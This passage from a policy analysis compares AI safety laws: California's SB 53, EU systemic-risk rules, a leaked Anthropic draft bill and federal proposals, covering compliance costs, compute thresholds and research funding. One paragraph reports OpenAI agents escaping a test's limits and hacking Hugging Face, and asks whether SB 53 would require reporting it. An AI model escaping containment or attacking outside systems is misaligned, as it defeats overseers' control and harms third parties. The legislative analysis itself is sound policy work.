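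Karpf's point applies most directly to the limit on how fast capabilities advance. If every company has to slow down together, the leader is more likely to stay ahead. Fixed compliance costs would also hurt a small rival more than they would hurt Anthropic. But the proposed duties fall mainly on the largest developers, and a power to block models would threaten whichever company has the most advanced ones.

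The leaked bill is stronger evidence of self-interest than the essays, but it does not fit Sacks's accusation very well. A company trying to burden its rivals would want demanding auditors and a powerful regulator. Anthropic's draft had undemanding auditors and a regulator that had to go to court, which suggests the company was protecting itself from the government. According to Hashim, Mowshowitz made a similar criticism. Legislators who worry about capture should examine the exemptions and obstacles a company asks for at least as closely as the duties it accepts.

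### What the record says about the objections

Opponents of these laws say that compliance is expensive, that paperwork does not show that a system is safe, and that a statute will lock in poor tests. The cost objection has the least support so far. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, several of which had published safety frameworks before the law required them. As McGuireWoods points out, the June draft's requirements would not apply to most businesses that merely use AI. However, a 90-day wait or a blocked release would cost a company far more than a report, and California's experience is little help in judging whether rules that impose them would be worth it.

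The complaint about paperwork has more merit, because SB 53 sets no standard for how safe a model must be. A company can comply and still release a dangerous one. The law was in force in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face. SB 53 may not even have required a report of the incident, because loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and deception counts only if it materially increases the risk of catastrophe. California could fix this by requiring companies to report near misses. The incident is a reason to improve the paperwork and add independent testing.

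Neither California nor the EU wrote a particular safety test into its law, so neither froze a poor test in place. Both did set a threshold for the computation used to train a model. If a developer learned to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, a model that had needed 5 × 10²⁶ operations would need 5 × 10²⁵. It would then fall outside SB 53 but remain under the EU's systemic risk rules. The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation, while California's stays the same until the legislature amends it.

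Anthropic's leaked bill had the opposite defect, in that it would have locked in the absence of a test rather than a bad one. According to Hashim, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or defined a safe model, and the states could not have filled the gap. Nat Purser, of the AI auditing organisation AVERI, argued that a law which overrides state safety rules should at least create federal ones that can evolve.

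### Research money in exchange for weaker duties

California's SB 53 dropped several of SB 1047's stricter duties and provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. SB 1047 had also included CalCompute, so the cluster was not a new concession to legislators in return for a weaker law. It also depends on funding that the legislature must approve separately.

The Great American AI Act would preempt state laws on model development for three years and, in exchange, require developers to accept federal audits and reports. The bill also includes research prizes and grants, but the summary lists no reduction in anyone's duties in return for them. If the sponsors had wanted research funding to replace regulation, they would have had little reason to add mandatory audits that California does not require.

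The science committee's bills fit the substitution claim better, although they do not show lawmakers trading regulation for research either. The committee's members were not choosing between research and audits, and the research bills may have advanced because almost nobody objected to them. But a member who voted for them could tell constituents that Congress was acting on AI safety, even though the bills required nothing of the companies that build AI.
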